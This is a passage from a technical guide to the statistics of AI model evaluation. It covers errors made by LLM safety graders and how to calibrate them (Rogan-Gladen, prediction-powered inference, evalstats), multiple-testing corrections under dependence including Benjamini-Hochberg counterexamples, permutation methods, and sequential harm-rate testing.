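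ℓ′ − 1.645 · √( ℓ′(1 − ℓ′)/n + ℓ²s(1 − s)/n₁ + (1 − ℓ)²f(1 − f)/n₀ ),

where n is the number of graded outputs, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of harmful and harmless outputs with human labels.

With a limit of 1%, s = 90% and f = 2%, the shifted limit is 2.88%. Even with 1,000 labelled harmless outputs, the standard error of f is 0.44 percentage points, almost half of the original limit. Feng and colleagues also derive a condition for when using the grader gives more power than using the human labels alone. Under their condition, if a model's real harm rate is 0.5% and the grader catches 90% of harmful outputs, f must be below about 0.22% for the grader to add power.

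Feng and colleagues' main simulation used a limit of 25%, where the condition is much easier to meet. The bound on the chance of wrongly clearing a model is also approximate, with an error that shrinks as the samples grow. They warn that the approximation may be poor when failures are rare, as they usually are under a strict safety limit.

### Errors that many verdicts share

The wording of the grading prompt and the version of the grader affect every verdict in a run. Feng and colleagues found that, on a set of toxic comments, combining prompts gave a higher catch rate and a lower false-flag rate than using a single prompt.

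If one run grades both models, a shift in the grader's behavior affects both and mostly cancels. It doesn't cancel if the team graded the old model in spring and the new one in autumn, after the provider had updated the grader. Suppose the false-flag rate varies between runs, with a mean of 3% and a standard deviation of one percentage point. If two models are equally harmful, a one-sided test at 0.05 then wrongly rejects about 19% of the time with 2,000 outputs per model, and about 38% of the time with 20,000. All the verdicts in a run form a single cluster with the same shift, so adding outputs doesn't average it out.

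The simplest precaution is to store the old outputs and grade them again together with the new ones, in random order. To learn how much the prompt's wording matters, the team has to repeat the grading with several differently worded prompts.

### How often graders err

Graders usually give the same verdict when the input is identical. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested this on general benchmarks where a grader compares two answers. On one benchmark, JudgeBench, individual runs of Qwen 3 8B matched its majority verdict 98.7% of the time. But swapping the order of the two answers changed its verdict on 36.7% of items, compared with only 2.2% for Claude Opus 4.6.

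In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) gave six graders the same responses in English and in machine translations into five other languages. On prompts about violence and similar harms, a grader's safe-or-unsafe verdicts agreed across languages 85% to 97% of the time, depending on the grader. The translations may have caused some of the changes in verdict.

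High agreement can be misleading when one verdict is much more common than the others. On prompts about regulated advice and automated decisions, Command-A's repeated verdicts agreed 98.7% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was only 0.09. Likewise, if 5% of outputs are harmful, a grader that never flags anything agrees with accurate human labels 95% of the time.

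Different graders often disagree. In *Style Over Substance* (2026), eight safety graders were unanimous on only 55.5% of replies. The paper also found that changing the style of a reply without changing its content could flip a grader's verdict. People checked 100 such flips and confirmed 90 as grader errors.

A grader's accuracy also seems to depend on which model's outputs it grades. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared safety graders with human labels on responses to harmful requests. When the requests contained no attack, the HarmBench grader was right on 45% of outputs from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% from Gemma-27B. Its accuracy is probably higher in ordinary use, because the sample included only outputs that another grader had flagged. The graders also often made the same mistakes. One was right on 54% of outputs overall, but on only 17% of those that all the others got wrong, so a panel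 vote would not remove many of these errors.

The clearest measurement of unequal error comes from a study outside safety. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) used Mistral Large to grade answers to biology questions. The grader's J was 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B, with a 95% interval for the difference of 0.13 to 0.46. In mathematics the difference was smaller, and its interval included zero. A grader with similar error rates for two models in one hazard category may therefore have different error rates for them in another.

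### Grading the same outputs again

In the earlier coin-flip example, changing three verdicts moved p* from 0.021 to 0.072. The simplest response is to grade once, store the verdicts and not regrade. The grader's independent random errors then add to the variation in the data, and the test is valid without an estimate of their size. However, the team must commit to using the first run, just as it would commit to a random seed. If it grades several times, twice the average of the p-values is a valid p-value, whatever the dependence between runs.

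Taking a majority vote over repeated runs of the grader reduces the noise in its verdicts. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, a majority vote needed 11 runs on average to match the verdict from 50 runs with 95% probability. But voting only recovers the grader's usual verdict, even when that verdict is wrong. If the grader flags a particular harmless output 60% of the time, a majority of 11 runs will flag it 75% of the time. Voting also changes s and f, so any calibration has to use majority verdicts too.

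A team can also treat the grader as a random layer by grading each output r times and using the share of flags as the score. An output flagged 6 times out of 11 then scores lower than one flagged all 11 times. As r grows, p* approaches the p-value based on the grader's underlying flag probabilities for those outputs. All r verdicts on an output form a cluster, so each null draw has to move them together. If new outputs are easy to generate, however, grading new ones once usually improves precision more than regrading old ones.

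None of these methods removes a systematic difference. With any number of regradings, the average scores of the two equally harmful models would still be 6.4% and 8.3%.

### Calibration on human labels

To remove the bias, the team needs some outputs with trustworthy labels, usually from people. The Rogan-Gladen estimator, long used in epidemiology, solves the formula for the graded rate to get the real one:

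θ̂ = (graded rate − f̂)/(ŝ − f̂).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies this correction to language-model graders. In the worked example, the correction gives (6.4% − 2%)/0.88 = 5% for the old model and (8.3% − 4%)/0.86 = 5% for the new one.

The estimator assumes that s and f are the same for the calibration outputs as for the outputs under test. The share of harmful outputs can differ between the two sets, so the team can add harmful examples to the calibration set to estimate s more accurately. Fiedler shows that using one calibration for every model to save labels can give badly wrong results. If the team uses s = 90% and f = 3% for both models in the worked example, the estimates are 3.9% and 6.1%. The correction divides by J, so it widens the false gap from 1.9 to 2.2 points. In the biology test, a shared calibration ranked the two models in the wrong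 order with high confidence.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and checking whether the values differ. This is a sensible minimum, but it can miss the problem when harm is rare. In the worked example, the two models have similar J values, 0.88 and 0.86, but their false-flag rates differ enough to mislead the test. To detect a difference between false-flag rates of 2% and 4% with 80% power, the team would need labels on about 1,100 harmless outputs from each model.

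Other methods use human labels differently. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) combines a few human labels with many graded outputs through constrained maximum likelihood. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) calibrates a grader across groups of outputs and raises its accuracy by about 4.6 percentage points on average. A more accurate grader can still have unequal errors, so higher accuracy doesn't make its raw verdicts safe to test. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) tests which features of an output explain the gap between graders and people, and suggests the Benjamini-Yekutieli correction when there are many.

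### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) estimates the grader's average error directly and subtracts it. If people label H outputs, the estimate is

θ̂ = graded rate − (1/H) · Σ (verdict − human label),

where the sum covers the H outputs and both labels are 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows that this is unbiased at any sample size.

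PPI makes no assumption about s and f, so they can differ between models, but the team must label a random sample of each model's outputs by hand. These labels must be reliable and must not have been used to tune the grading prompt, because tuning on them would make the grader look more accurate on those outputs than on the rest.

A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the grader's contribution by a weight estimated from the data, which is near 1 for an accurate grader and near 0 for a useless one. The table applies these methods to the worked example, in which the real gap is zero. It assumes human labels on 400 of each model's 2,000 outputs and uses the ideal weight for PPI++.

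| Method | Average estimated gap (points) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Human labels only | 0 | 1.5 |
| PPI | 0 | 1.6 |
| PPI++ | 0 | 1.2 |

Plain PPI is slightly less precise here than ignoring the grader, because the grader's errors vary almost as much as harm does. With PPI++, the 400 labels give about the same precision as 790 labels without the grader for the old model, and 630 for the new one. The standard error is still larger than the one computed from raw verdicts alone, which omits the uncertainty about the grader.

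Each corrected test produces its own p-value, which can go into Holm's procedure like any other. The approach also works with null draws, since Gao, Sicilia and Shi applied PPI to a paired permutation test in August 2026.

### The evalstats package

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) presents evalstats, a free Python package that automates these corrections. The user supplies the grader's scores and human labels for a random sample of them. The package then chooses a test, corrects its result with a version of PPI++ and adjusts for multiple comparisons.

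Arawjo implemented PPI versions of nine common tests and checked them at a significance level of 0.05. With simulated grader biases, tests on raw scores rejected true null hypotheses 15% to 17% of the time on average, while the corrected tests did so 4% to 5% of the time. With scores from real graders, the rates were 57% to 97% for tests on raw scores and 4% to 6% for the corrected tests. The raw rates are so high partly because the setup was deliberately harsh, with a different grader scoring the same items for each group.

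Raw scores can produce many false positives even when the grader agrees closely with people. For five-point ratings, the false positive rate was highest when common agreement measures were between 0.8 and 0.9, a range researchers call almost perfect, because a small bias is easier to detect when the grader adds little random noise. For pass/fail verdicts, higher agreement reduced the risk, but the false positive rate was still about 37% in one case with a Cohen's kappa (a chance-corrected measure of agreement) of 0.81.

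In a demonstration with real data, six graders scored 860 student essays on four topics, and their average scores agreed with human ratings at a weighted kappa of 0.66. A test for differences between topics gave p = 0.00019 on the graders' raw scores, and three of the six pairs of topics still differed significantly after Holm's correction. The human ratings of all the essays showed no significant difference (p = 0.47). With PPI and 30 human labels per topic, the p-value was 0.31. Arawjo repeated the PPI test with 300 random choices of which essays to label, and it rejected the null hypothesis in 5% of them.

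Arawjo also compared multiple-testing corrections on simulated scores without grader error. Each simulation compared all pairs among 3 to 20 conditions, such as models or prompts. In the table, power is the share of runs in which the best condition differed significantly from every other condition.

| Correction | FWER, pass/fail | Power, pass/fail | FWER, continuous | Power, continuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
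| Bonferroni | 2.3% | 21.0% | 3.1% | 39.3% |
| Holm | 2.3% | 21.9% | 3.1% | 40.5% |
| Shaffer | 2.3% | 22.8% | 3.1% | 41.6% |
| Romano-Wolf | 3.5% | 22.8% | 4.0% | 41.5% |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | 2.5% | 26.0% | 3.5% | 45.5% |

Benjamini-Hochberg's FWER stays below 5% here, but the method controls the FWER only when every null hypothesis is true. With at least 30 items, Arawjo prefers Romano-Wolf, a resampling method that accounts for correlation between tests. But Shaffer's refinement of Holm had practically the same power in these simulations, and Romano-Wolf's FWER reached 7.8% on real pass/fail data with 10 items.

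Arawjo recommends Shaffer's method for smaller samples and for very lopsided pass/fail data, where at least one group has fewer than five cases of its rarer outcome. Safety evaluations will often produce such data, since 80 outputs with a harm rate of 5% contain only four harmful ones on average.

Arawjo tested the whole package on simulated data, with Shaffer's correction for the PPI tests, and found an error rate of 3.7%. With three conditions, PPI raised power by an average of about 9 percentage points over human labels alone.

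These results depend on random labelling. When the simulated labellers favoured certain items, such as suspicious or borderline ones, the Friedman test's false positive rate reached 59% in the worst case. The paired t-test's rate averaged 5.4% but reached 22%.

Arawjo advises at least 30 human labels per condition and a squared correlation of at least 0.4 between grader and human labels, which makes each human label worth about one and a half labels used without the grader. The worked example meets the correlation requirement, with 0.61 for the old model and 0.46 for the new one. But 30 labels are too few when harm is this rare. A sample of 30 outputs contains no harmful one 21% of the time. In about 13% of cases, people and the grader would agree on all 60 labelled outputs, leaving no disagreements for PPI to use in estimating the grader's error. evalstats currently treats such a grader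 as perfect, and Arawjo suggests adding a few artificial disagreements to the labelled data.

For pass/fail verdicts, Arawjo validated only two of the nine tests, Welch's t-test and the paired t-test. The checks on individual tests also used a significance level of 0.05, so they provide little evidence that a corrected p-value is accurate near 0.00025, the Bonferroni threshold for a suite of 200 tests.

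## Correlated tests across a suite

Tests in a suite often share items, outputs, a grader or one of the models, so their chance errors tend to be correlated. Holm's procedure controls the family-wise error rate however the tests are related, provided each p-value is valid. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure needs an assumption about how the tests are related to guarantee control of the false discovery rate.

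### Why Benjamini-Hochberg needs an assumption

Holm's proof only adds up the probabilities that individual true null hypotheses have small p-values, so it works under any dependence. The FDR is also a sum, but each term depends on several tests, because a rejected true null hypothesis adds 1/R to the false share of rejections, where R is the total number of rejections. Suppose the tests are independent, and the other p-values are such that the procedure will make r rejections if it rejects a given true null hypothesis. It rejects that hypothesis when its p-value is at most rα/m, which has probability rα/m, and the rejection then adds 1/r. The expected contribution is therefore α/m for every r, and the m₀ true null hypotheses together give an FDR of m₀α/m. If the tests are dependent, a p-value may be small mostly when R is also small, so this calculation no longer holds.

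Dependence between tests can raise the false discovery rate (FDR) of Benjamini-Hochberg above α, even in a suite of two tests. When both null hypotheses are true and α = 0.05, the procedure rejects at least one of them if either p-value is at most 0.025 or both are at most 0.05. With independent tests, this happens exactly 5% of the time. Now suppose the p-values are never both below 0.025, but whenever one lies between 0.025 and 0.05, the other is equal to it. The first p-value is below 0.025 in 2.5% of studies, the second in another 2.5%, and both are between 0.025 and 0.05 in a further 2.5%. The FDR is therefore 7.5%, although each p-value is valid on its own. Holm's procedure stays at 5% because it rejects only when at least one p-value is at most 0.025.

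No dependence can do worse than this with two tests. To find the limit for m tests, divide the range from 0 to α into m bands of width α/m. If a true null hypothesis has its p-value in the r-th band, the procedure can reject it only when R is at least r, so it adds at most 1/r. Each band has probability α/m, which gives

FDR ≤ (m₀/m) · α · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m).

### The Benjamini-Yekutieli correction and its cost

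Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli's 2001 correction divides α by the sum in this bound. For 200 tests the sum is 5.88, so a team that wants an FDR of 5% has to test at 0.0085.

Suppose 20 of the 200 tests show clear regressions. The critical value at rank 20 falls from 0.005 to 0.00085, so the team needs about 36% more items to detect an effect of a given size at that threshold with 80% power. With a fixed number of null draws per test, the minimum needed for a single rejection also rises, from 3,999 to 23,512.

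The Benjamini-Yekutieli correction is a poor choice when the team expects few rejections. If it rejects five or fewer of the 200 hypotheses, each rejected hypothesis has a p-value below Bonferroni's threshold of 0.00025. Holm's procedure then rejects the same hypotheses, and perhaps more, while also controlling the FWER.

### Positive dependence

Benjamini and Yekutieli also proved that the original procedure needs no adjustment under PRDS. This condition concerns events that, if true, stay true when any of the p-values rise, such as "fewer than five of the p-values are below 0.01". PRDS requires that, for each true null hypothesis, the probability of every such event conditional on that hypothesis's p-value never falls as that p-value rises. In symbols, P(p ∈ D | pᵢ = t) must not decrease in t for any true null hypothesis i, where p is the list of all p-values and D is any set of such lists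 where raising entries of a list in D always gives another list in D.

The two-test example violates PRDS because when the first p-value rises from just below 0.025 to just above it, the second falls from some larger value to about 0.025.

The proof that PRDS is enough uses the event R ≤ r, which can't stop being true when p-values rise. A true null hypothesis with p-value pᵢ contributes at most α/m times the sum, over r from 1 to m, of

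P(R ≤ r | pᵢ ≤ rα/m) − P(R ≤ r − 1 | pᵢ ≤ rα/m).

Under PRDS, replacing the second term's condition with pᵢ ≤ (r − 1)α/m doesn't increase that term. Each second term then cancels the first term for the previous r, and what remains of the sum is at most 1. The contribution is therefore at most α/m, as with independent tests. Ghosh and Sarkar (2026), in *Further Results on Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, point out that a weaker condition than PRDS is enough, because the argument involves only small p-values and the number of rejections.

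For one-sided tests with normally distributed statistics, PRDS holds if each true null's statistic is uncorrelated or positively correlated with every other statistic. Averages over many items are roughly normal, so a team running such tests can begin checking for PRDS by looking at the signs of the correlations.

### Which dependence a suite has

The relevant correlations are between chance errors, with the true state of the models held fixed. Benchmark scores are also correlated for a different reason, which is that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. *ProactBench* (2026) compared the scores of 16 models on six existing benchmarks, and 13 of the 15 correlations between benchmarks remained significant after Holm's correction. But if a team compares two particular models on six benchmarks, with separate items and outputs for each, the chance errors can still be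 independent. The p-values may all be small because the new model is worse at everything, but that does not invalidate Benjamini-Hochberg.

A shared baseline correlates the errors. When a team compares many new models with one old model on the same benchmark, and the old model happens to score too well on this sample, every new model looks worse than it should in comparison. If the models have equal variances and equal covariances, any two of the comparisons have a correlation of 1/2. This positive correlation is harmless for one-sided tests. With two such tests and both null hypotheses true, the FDR is about 4.7% instead of 5%.

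The correlation becomes negative when the shared model is on opposite sides of two comparisons. On a leaderboard, a lucky score for model B makes "A is better than B" look less likely and "B is better than C" look more likely. Under the same assumptions, the correlation is −1/2, so a series of one-sided tests between neighbours on a leaderboard does not satisfy PRDS.

Scoring one set of outputs for both harmlessness and helpfulness can have the same effect. Suppose a model refuses 40% of a set of borderline requests, each refusal counts as unhelpful but harmless, and a quarter of the other outputs are harmful. A sample that happens to contain too many refusals will make the model look less helpful and less harmful than it is. The correlation between the harmful and unhelpful verdicts is −0.34. Two one-sided tests, one for more harm and one for less help, have the same correlation if the old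 and new models behave alike.

This negative correlation breaks the assumption but has little effect here. If neither harm nor helpfulness has changed, Benjamini-Hochberg gives a false alarm in 5.01% of studies. The larger violations occur only when some null hypotheses are true and others are false.

If a team has stored verdicts, it can permute the labels for all tests together and calculate the correlations between the resulting statistics, rather than guess the signs of those correlations.

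### A sycophancy study with 166 tests

Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, argue explicitly for positive dependence, which few papers on language models do. They trained small models to resist a user's stated opinion, using a reward that requires no correct answers. They applied Benjamini-Hochberg at 0.05 to all 166 tests in the paper as one family. The procedure rejected 77 null hypotheses with p-values up to 0.0228, against a critical value of 0.0232.

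Every test was a one-sided test for improvement. Mytsyk and colleagues argue that tests within a training run share items and a starting model, so positive dependence is the plausible case. The shared starting model supports this because it is the baseline for these tests, and if its score is too low by chance, all the models trained from it appear to have improved.

Shared items are weaker support, because the sign of the correlation they create depends on what the tests measure. The paper's sycophancy score counts the questions on which a model changes its answer when the user states an opinion. On questions that the model gets wrong under this pressure, also getting them wrong without pressure lowers its accuracy without pressure but improves its sycophancy score, because the answer hasn't changed. On questions that it gets right under pressure, the two measures move together. In the main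 experiment, accuracy under pressure was 80% before training and 93% after, so the positive correlation probably outweighs the negative, but nobody has checked this for all 166 tests.

The headline result doesn't depend on the argument. On 100 test questions, the share of changed answers fell from 23% to 4%, which gives a p-value of about 0.00004. This is below 0.000053, the smallest Benjamini-Yekutieli critical value for 166 tests. The rise in accuracy from 80% to 93% is less secure, with a p-value of about 0.0036. It would remain significant under Benjamini-Yekutieli only if at least 68 of the 166 tests did.

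Real effects can be correlated across tests, as well as errors. In one training run in the study, the model collapsed and gave the same answer to nearly every question. Its accuracy fell by 25 percentage points, but its sycophancy score improved significantly under one of the two prompts because it no longer changed its answers under pressure. Both changes were real effects of the collapse, and no multiple-testing correction would have removed the misleading improvement. Mytsyk and colleagues marked the improvement in their table.

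### Two-sided tests and the counterexample of July 2026

If the tests had been two-sided, positive correlation would not have been enough, because a two-sided p-value is small when the statistic is far from zero in either direction. Suppose a true null's statistic is positively correlated with the statistic of a real, positive effect. If the null's statistic is far above zero, the effect's statistic is probably higher than usual and its p-value lower. If the null's statistic is equally far below zero, the null's p-value is just as small, but the effect's statistic is probably lower than usual and its p-value higher.

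Statisticians had long believed that Benjamini-Hochberg controls the FDR for two-sided tests with normal statistics, whatever their correlations. Simulations supported this, and a 2010 review by Benjamini called the evidence convincing but noted that a full proof was missing. *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR* (Dobriban, 2026) disproved the conjecture in July. Dobriban gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Pro the definition of the procedure and asked it to prove or disprove the conjecture. After about 90 minutes, the model produced a counterexample, a proof and code for the numerical part, which Dobriban then checked.

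In the counterexample, 96% of the null hypotheses are true, and one random factor affects every test statistic. When the factor is far from zero, the statistics for the true nulls shift in the same direction, so more of them end up far from zero. The statistics for the real effects shift in the opposite direction. If the factor has one sign, this strengthens the real effects, which increases the number of rejections and loosens the critical value for the other tests. If it has the other sign, the real effects weaken, and a larger share of the rejections are false.

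At α = 0.01, the FDR exceeds 0.0104 once the number of tests is large enough. Almost all of the problem comes from unusual datasets. The proof shows that the average false share is at least 0.6% when the factor is within one standard deviation of zero, and at least 39% when it is between three and four standard deviations above zero.

Dobriban also simulated 100,000 datasets for each of 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 tests. With 20,000 tests, the estimated FDR was 0.01036 (95% interval 0.01016 to 0.01056). The intervals for the two smaller sizes included 0.01, so the simulations could not detect any excess over 0.01 there.

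### How bad it can get

In October, Lei (2026) constructed much worse cases in *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?*. His examples get arbitrarily close to the FDRs in the table, so the true worst-case FDRs are at least this high.

| Nominal level α | Two-sided tests | One-sided tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.4% | 1.8% |
| 5% | 6.3% | 8.1% |
| 10% | 12.1% | 15.2% |
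| 20% | 23.1% | 28.0% |

As α falls, the excess grows relative to α, and Lei proves that this relative excess has no upper limit. But it grows slowly, with his two-sided formula giving a ratio of 1.26 at α = 0.05 and about 1.8 at α = 10⁻⁶.

In the limit of the two-sided construction at 0.05, exactly 5% of rejections are false in 84% of datasets. The share is higher in most of the other datasets, and in about 0.3% of all datasets every rejection is false. Someone who repeated the study a few times would probably not notice anything unusual.

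In the one-sided construction, the true nulls are correlated positively with each other and negatively with the real effects. A safety suite could have this pattern if, for example, a new model is less helpful but no more harmful, and the team scores the same outputs for many kinds of harm and for helpfulness. A sample with too few refusals then raises all the harm statistics together and hides some of the lost helpfulness. But Lei's examples use carefully tuned effect sizes and very many tests, so an ordinary suite with this pattern should come out closer to 5%.

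*On the false discovery rate of one-sided p-values under Gaussian dependence* (Lyu and Wang, November 2026) shows that the FDR can exceed α with only eight one-sided tests. Its example has six true nulls, two real effects, and an FDR of 5.25% at α = 0.05. One arrangement that gives this value has three true nulls with the same p-value, U, and three with the p-value 1 − U. If U is at most 0.01875, the procedure rejects the first three, and every rejection is false. If U is between 0.01875 and 0.03125, the procedure would not reject those three alone, but the two real effects have p-values of 0.03125, so it rejects all five. The same happens when 1 − U is small. The FDR is then 2 × (0.01875 + 0.0125 × 3/5), or 5.25%. Rejecting the real effects lowers the share of rejections that are false, but their p-values also cause the procedure to reject true nulls that it would otherwise not reject. The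 p-values of the real effects have to jump when U or 1 − U crosses 0.01875, which ordinary shifts in an average score would not produce.

The guarantees are stronger when there are no real effects. Lyu and Wang prove that if all null hypotheses are true and no correlation is positive, the FDR of one-sided tests at α = 0.05 is at most 5.147%, however many tests there are. For two-sided tests with all null hypotheses true, Zhang (2026) proves in *Exact Simes inequalities for two-sided Gaussian tests* that the FDR of three tests at α = 0.05 is at most 5%, whatever their correlations. For any larger fixed number of tests, the FDR is also at most α when α is small enough, but the proof does not give a threshold, and the general case is open.

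### Upper limits

These examples give lower bounds on the worst-case FDR, and the known upper bounds are much higher. For 200 tests with arbitrary dependence, the Benjamini-Yekutieli bound at α = 0.05 is 29%.

Knowing the correlations between tests can give a tighter bound on the FDR. Ghosh and Sarkar derive an upper bound for two-sided normal tests with a known correlation matrix. If all 200 null hypotheses are true and every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.1, their bound is about 8%. With a correlation of 0.5, as in the shared-baseline example, it is 60%, so the Benjamini-Yekutieli bound is tighter.

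Lei proves that, for small α, statistics with a single common factor can't do substantially worse than his examples. He conjectures that the same is true for all normal statistics, and reports that neither he nor OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could disprove it. A proof would not show whether this holds at α = 0.05, because the conjecture concerns the limit as α approaches zero.

*A Dimension-Free Bound on the FDR of the Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure* (Shang and Guo, 2026) proves a limit on the false discovery rate that doesn't grow with the number of tests. The limit covers one-sided and two-sided normal tests that can be ordered so that correlations shrink as tests get further apart. A suite would qualify if tests that share data fell into small, independent groups, but not if all its tests shared a baseline, because the correlation would never shrink.

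The limit is also too loose to use. With all null hypotheses true and α = 0.05, it is about 15 times α, or roughly 75%. By comparison, the Benjamini-Yekutieli factor is 9.8 for 10,000 tests and doesn't reach 15 until there are more than a million. In Shang and Guo's simulations, however, with all null hypotheses true and α = 0.1, the FDR was between 0.09 and 0.11 for every number of tests up to about a million.

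For normal statistics, then, a team that intends an FDR of 5% seems realistically at risk of getting perhaps 6% to 8%, though nobody has proved a limit that low for a suite of 200. P-values with other kinds of dependence can behave differently. *Discovering What You Can Control* (2026) tested which observed variables a reinforcement-learning agent can influence, and included decoys that imitate the real ones. Of the discoveries, 8.7% were false with Benjamini-Hochberg at 0.05, and none were with Benjamini-Yekutieli. One benchmark can't establish the average proportion of false discoveries, but the decoys were related to the real variables by design, which is a good reason to prefer Benjamini-Yekutieli, the safer correction.

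### An FDR of 5% can still mean many false alarms at once

Positively correlated tests can produce many false rejections in a single study even when the FDR guarantee holds. Suppose a team compares 200 new model variants with one old model, and none of the variants is worse. The one-sided tests have correlations of 1/2, so they satisfy PRDS and the FDR is at most 5%. But in about one study in 160, the old model's score is at least 2.5 standard errors too high by chance. When it is 2.5 standard errors too high, Benjamini-Hochberg wrongly rejects roughly 50 of the 200 null hypotheses, while Holm's procedure would reject one or two.

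All fifty results depend on the same old-model score, which was high by chance, so their agreement is not strong evidence. Testing the old model on more items would reduce the risk of this error more efficiently than testing each variant on more items. If the team finds many regressions against the same baseline, it should evaluate the baseline again on new items before investigating each regression.

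### Permuting all benchmarks together

Holm and Benjamini-Yekutieli protect against the worst possible dependence, which the suite probably doesn't have. Peter Westfall and Stanley Young developed a resampling method in the early 1990s that uses the dependence in the data instead. For two models with stored outputs on the same prompts, it works as follows:

1. Flip one coin for each prompt. If it lands heads, swap the two models' outputs, together with every score those outputs received.
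2. Recalculate all m test statistics from the relabelled data, each divided by its standard error so that they are on the same scale. Keep only the largest.
3. Repeat this B times.
4. For each test, count the draws in which the largest statistic was at least as large as that test's observed statistic. If the count is L, the adjusted p-value is (1 + L)/(1 + B). Reject the null hypothesis if this is at most α.

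Each null draw keeps an output's harmlessness and helpfulness scores together, so the draws have the same kind of correlation between tests as the data. Benchmarks with different prompts go into the same draw but get separate coin flips.

The method controls the FWER for any B if the model labels are jointly interchangeable across all tests whose null hypotheses are true. For the largest statistic among these tests, the observed value and the B resampled values are then exchangeable. By the same rank argument as for a single sampled p-value, the observed value ranks within the top share α with probability at most α. In each resample, the largest statistic over all tests is at least as large as the largest among the true nulls, so the method rejects a true null only when that observed value ranks within the top share α.

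The adjusted p-value is compared with α, not α/m, so 19 draws are enough to make a rejection possible at 0.05 even with 200 tests, whereas Holm's procedure would need 3,999 draws per test. With only 19 draws, the rejections would depend heavily on the seed, but 9,999 joint draws take little compute if the verdicts are stored. A step-down version removes the rejected hypotheses and repeats the comparison for the rest with the same draws. Like Holm's procedure, it controls the FWER because all true nulls are still in the comparison when the first false rejection occurs.

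The gain from accounting for correlation depends on how strongly the tests are correlated. With 200 one-sided normal tests and a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, a test is significant if its p-value is below about 0.0007, compared with 0.00025 under Bonferroni. With independent tests, the two thresholds are almost the same. In Arawjo's pass/fail simulations, a correction based on the largest statistic came closer to the permitted FWER than Holm's did (4.9% against 3.8% with 1,000 items), but its power to identify the best condition was no higher.

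Joint interchangeability requires more than equal failure rates. Two models could have the same rates of harmful and unhelpful outputs, but one model's harmful outputs might also be its unhelpful ones, while the other model's are separate outputs. Each null hypothesis about a rate is then true, but swapping outputs between the models mixes two patterns of dependence, so the FWER guarantee is only approximate. If prompts come in clusters, the team also has to flip one coin per cluster to decide whether to swap all of its outputs.

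Shuffling labels is harder to do correctly when a team compares several models. Suppose a team shuffles the labels of models A, B and C to test whether A and B are equally harmful, and C almost never causes harm. The null draws then assign some of C's harmless outputs to A and B, so the permuted difference between A and B varies less than it should, and the test can reject too easily. Shuffling labels only between A and B fixes that comparison, but the draws no longer capture how it correlates with the comparisons involving C. For a leaderboard or a baseline shared by many models, it is simpler to control the FWER with Holm's procedure or the FDR with Benjamini-Yekutieli.

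## Testing hypotheses while model outputs arrive

All the tests so far started with a complete set of outputs. A safety team often samples some outputs, looks at the results, and decides whether to sample more or test something else. Increasingly, a language model makes these decisions. The p-values of Fischer and colleagues let a team stop taking null draws early, but only while the data stay fixed. Here, each new batch of outputs adds data and changes the exact p-value.

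### Why checking after every batch inflates error

Suppose a team collects outputs in ten equal batches. After each batch it calculates an ordinary p-value from all the data so far and rejects the null hypothesis as soon as the p-value is at most 0.05. If the null hypothesis is true, the team rejects it nearly 20% of the time. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* recounts that McPherson calculated this figure for medical trials. The rate is lower than the 40% that ten independent tests would give because successive checks share most of their data, so their p-values tend to be similar. With 100 checks the rate is about 37%.

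McPherson also found that a threshold of 1.07% at each of the ten checks keeps the overall error rate at 5%. Repeated checking therefore multiplies the error rate by 4.7 at that threshold, compared with just under 4 at a threshold of 5%. The factor approaches ten as the threshold falls, so repeated checking inflates the error rate by a larger factor in a suite with a strict correction.

This remedy requires the team to fix the number of checks in advance, which doesn't suit an open-ended search. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) links the recent reproducibility crisis in science largely to misuse of p-values in such settings, especially peeking at them.

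### A harm rate that a team can check at any time

Suppose again that a developer wants to show that a model's harm rate is below 1%. Lai's intervals, which earlier enclosed an exact p-value, also work for a harm rate, where n is now the number of independent outputs and x the number of harmful ones. The developer clears the model once the interval's upper end is at most 1%, fails it once the lower end is above 1%, and otherwise continues sampling. With probability at least 1 − β, the intervals contain the true harm rate at every sample size, so the developer can check after every output. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same kind of stopping rule for hallucinations.

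This freedom requires more outputs. With β = 0.05, the developer can clear the model after 984 harmless outputs in a row, while a test with a fixed sample size would need 299. If 0.5% of outputs are harmful, clearing the model takes about 5,900 outputs.

The choice of formula matters even more. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), which monitors experiments on models' internal mechanisms, gives the n-th check an error allowance of 6β/(π²n²), which sums to β over all n. The method is simple, but it would need about 139,000 harmless outputs to show that the rate is below the 1% limit, because its intervals are wide enough for a rate of 50%, where outputs vary most. The intervals in *Chance-Constrained Inference* are narrower and would need about 32,000, but their allowance for repeated checks is too small to cover every sample size. If the true rate were 50%, some interval would eventually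 miss it, although at rates near 1% the intervals are wide enough that this doesn't matter.

A confidence sequence can also reduce the cost of running an ordinary benchmark. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses historical data to predict a model's results, then uses the predictions to choose which questions to ask next. The intervals remain valid even if the predictions are poor.

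### E-values

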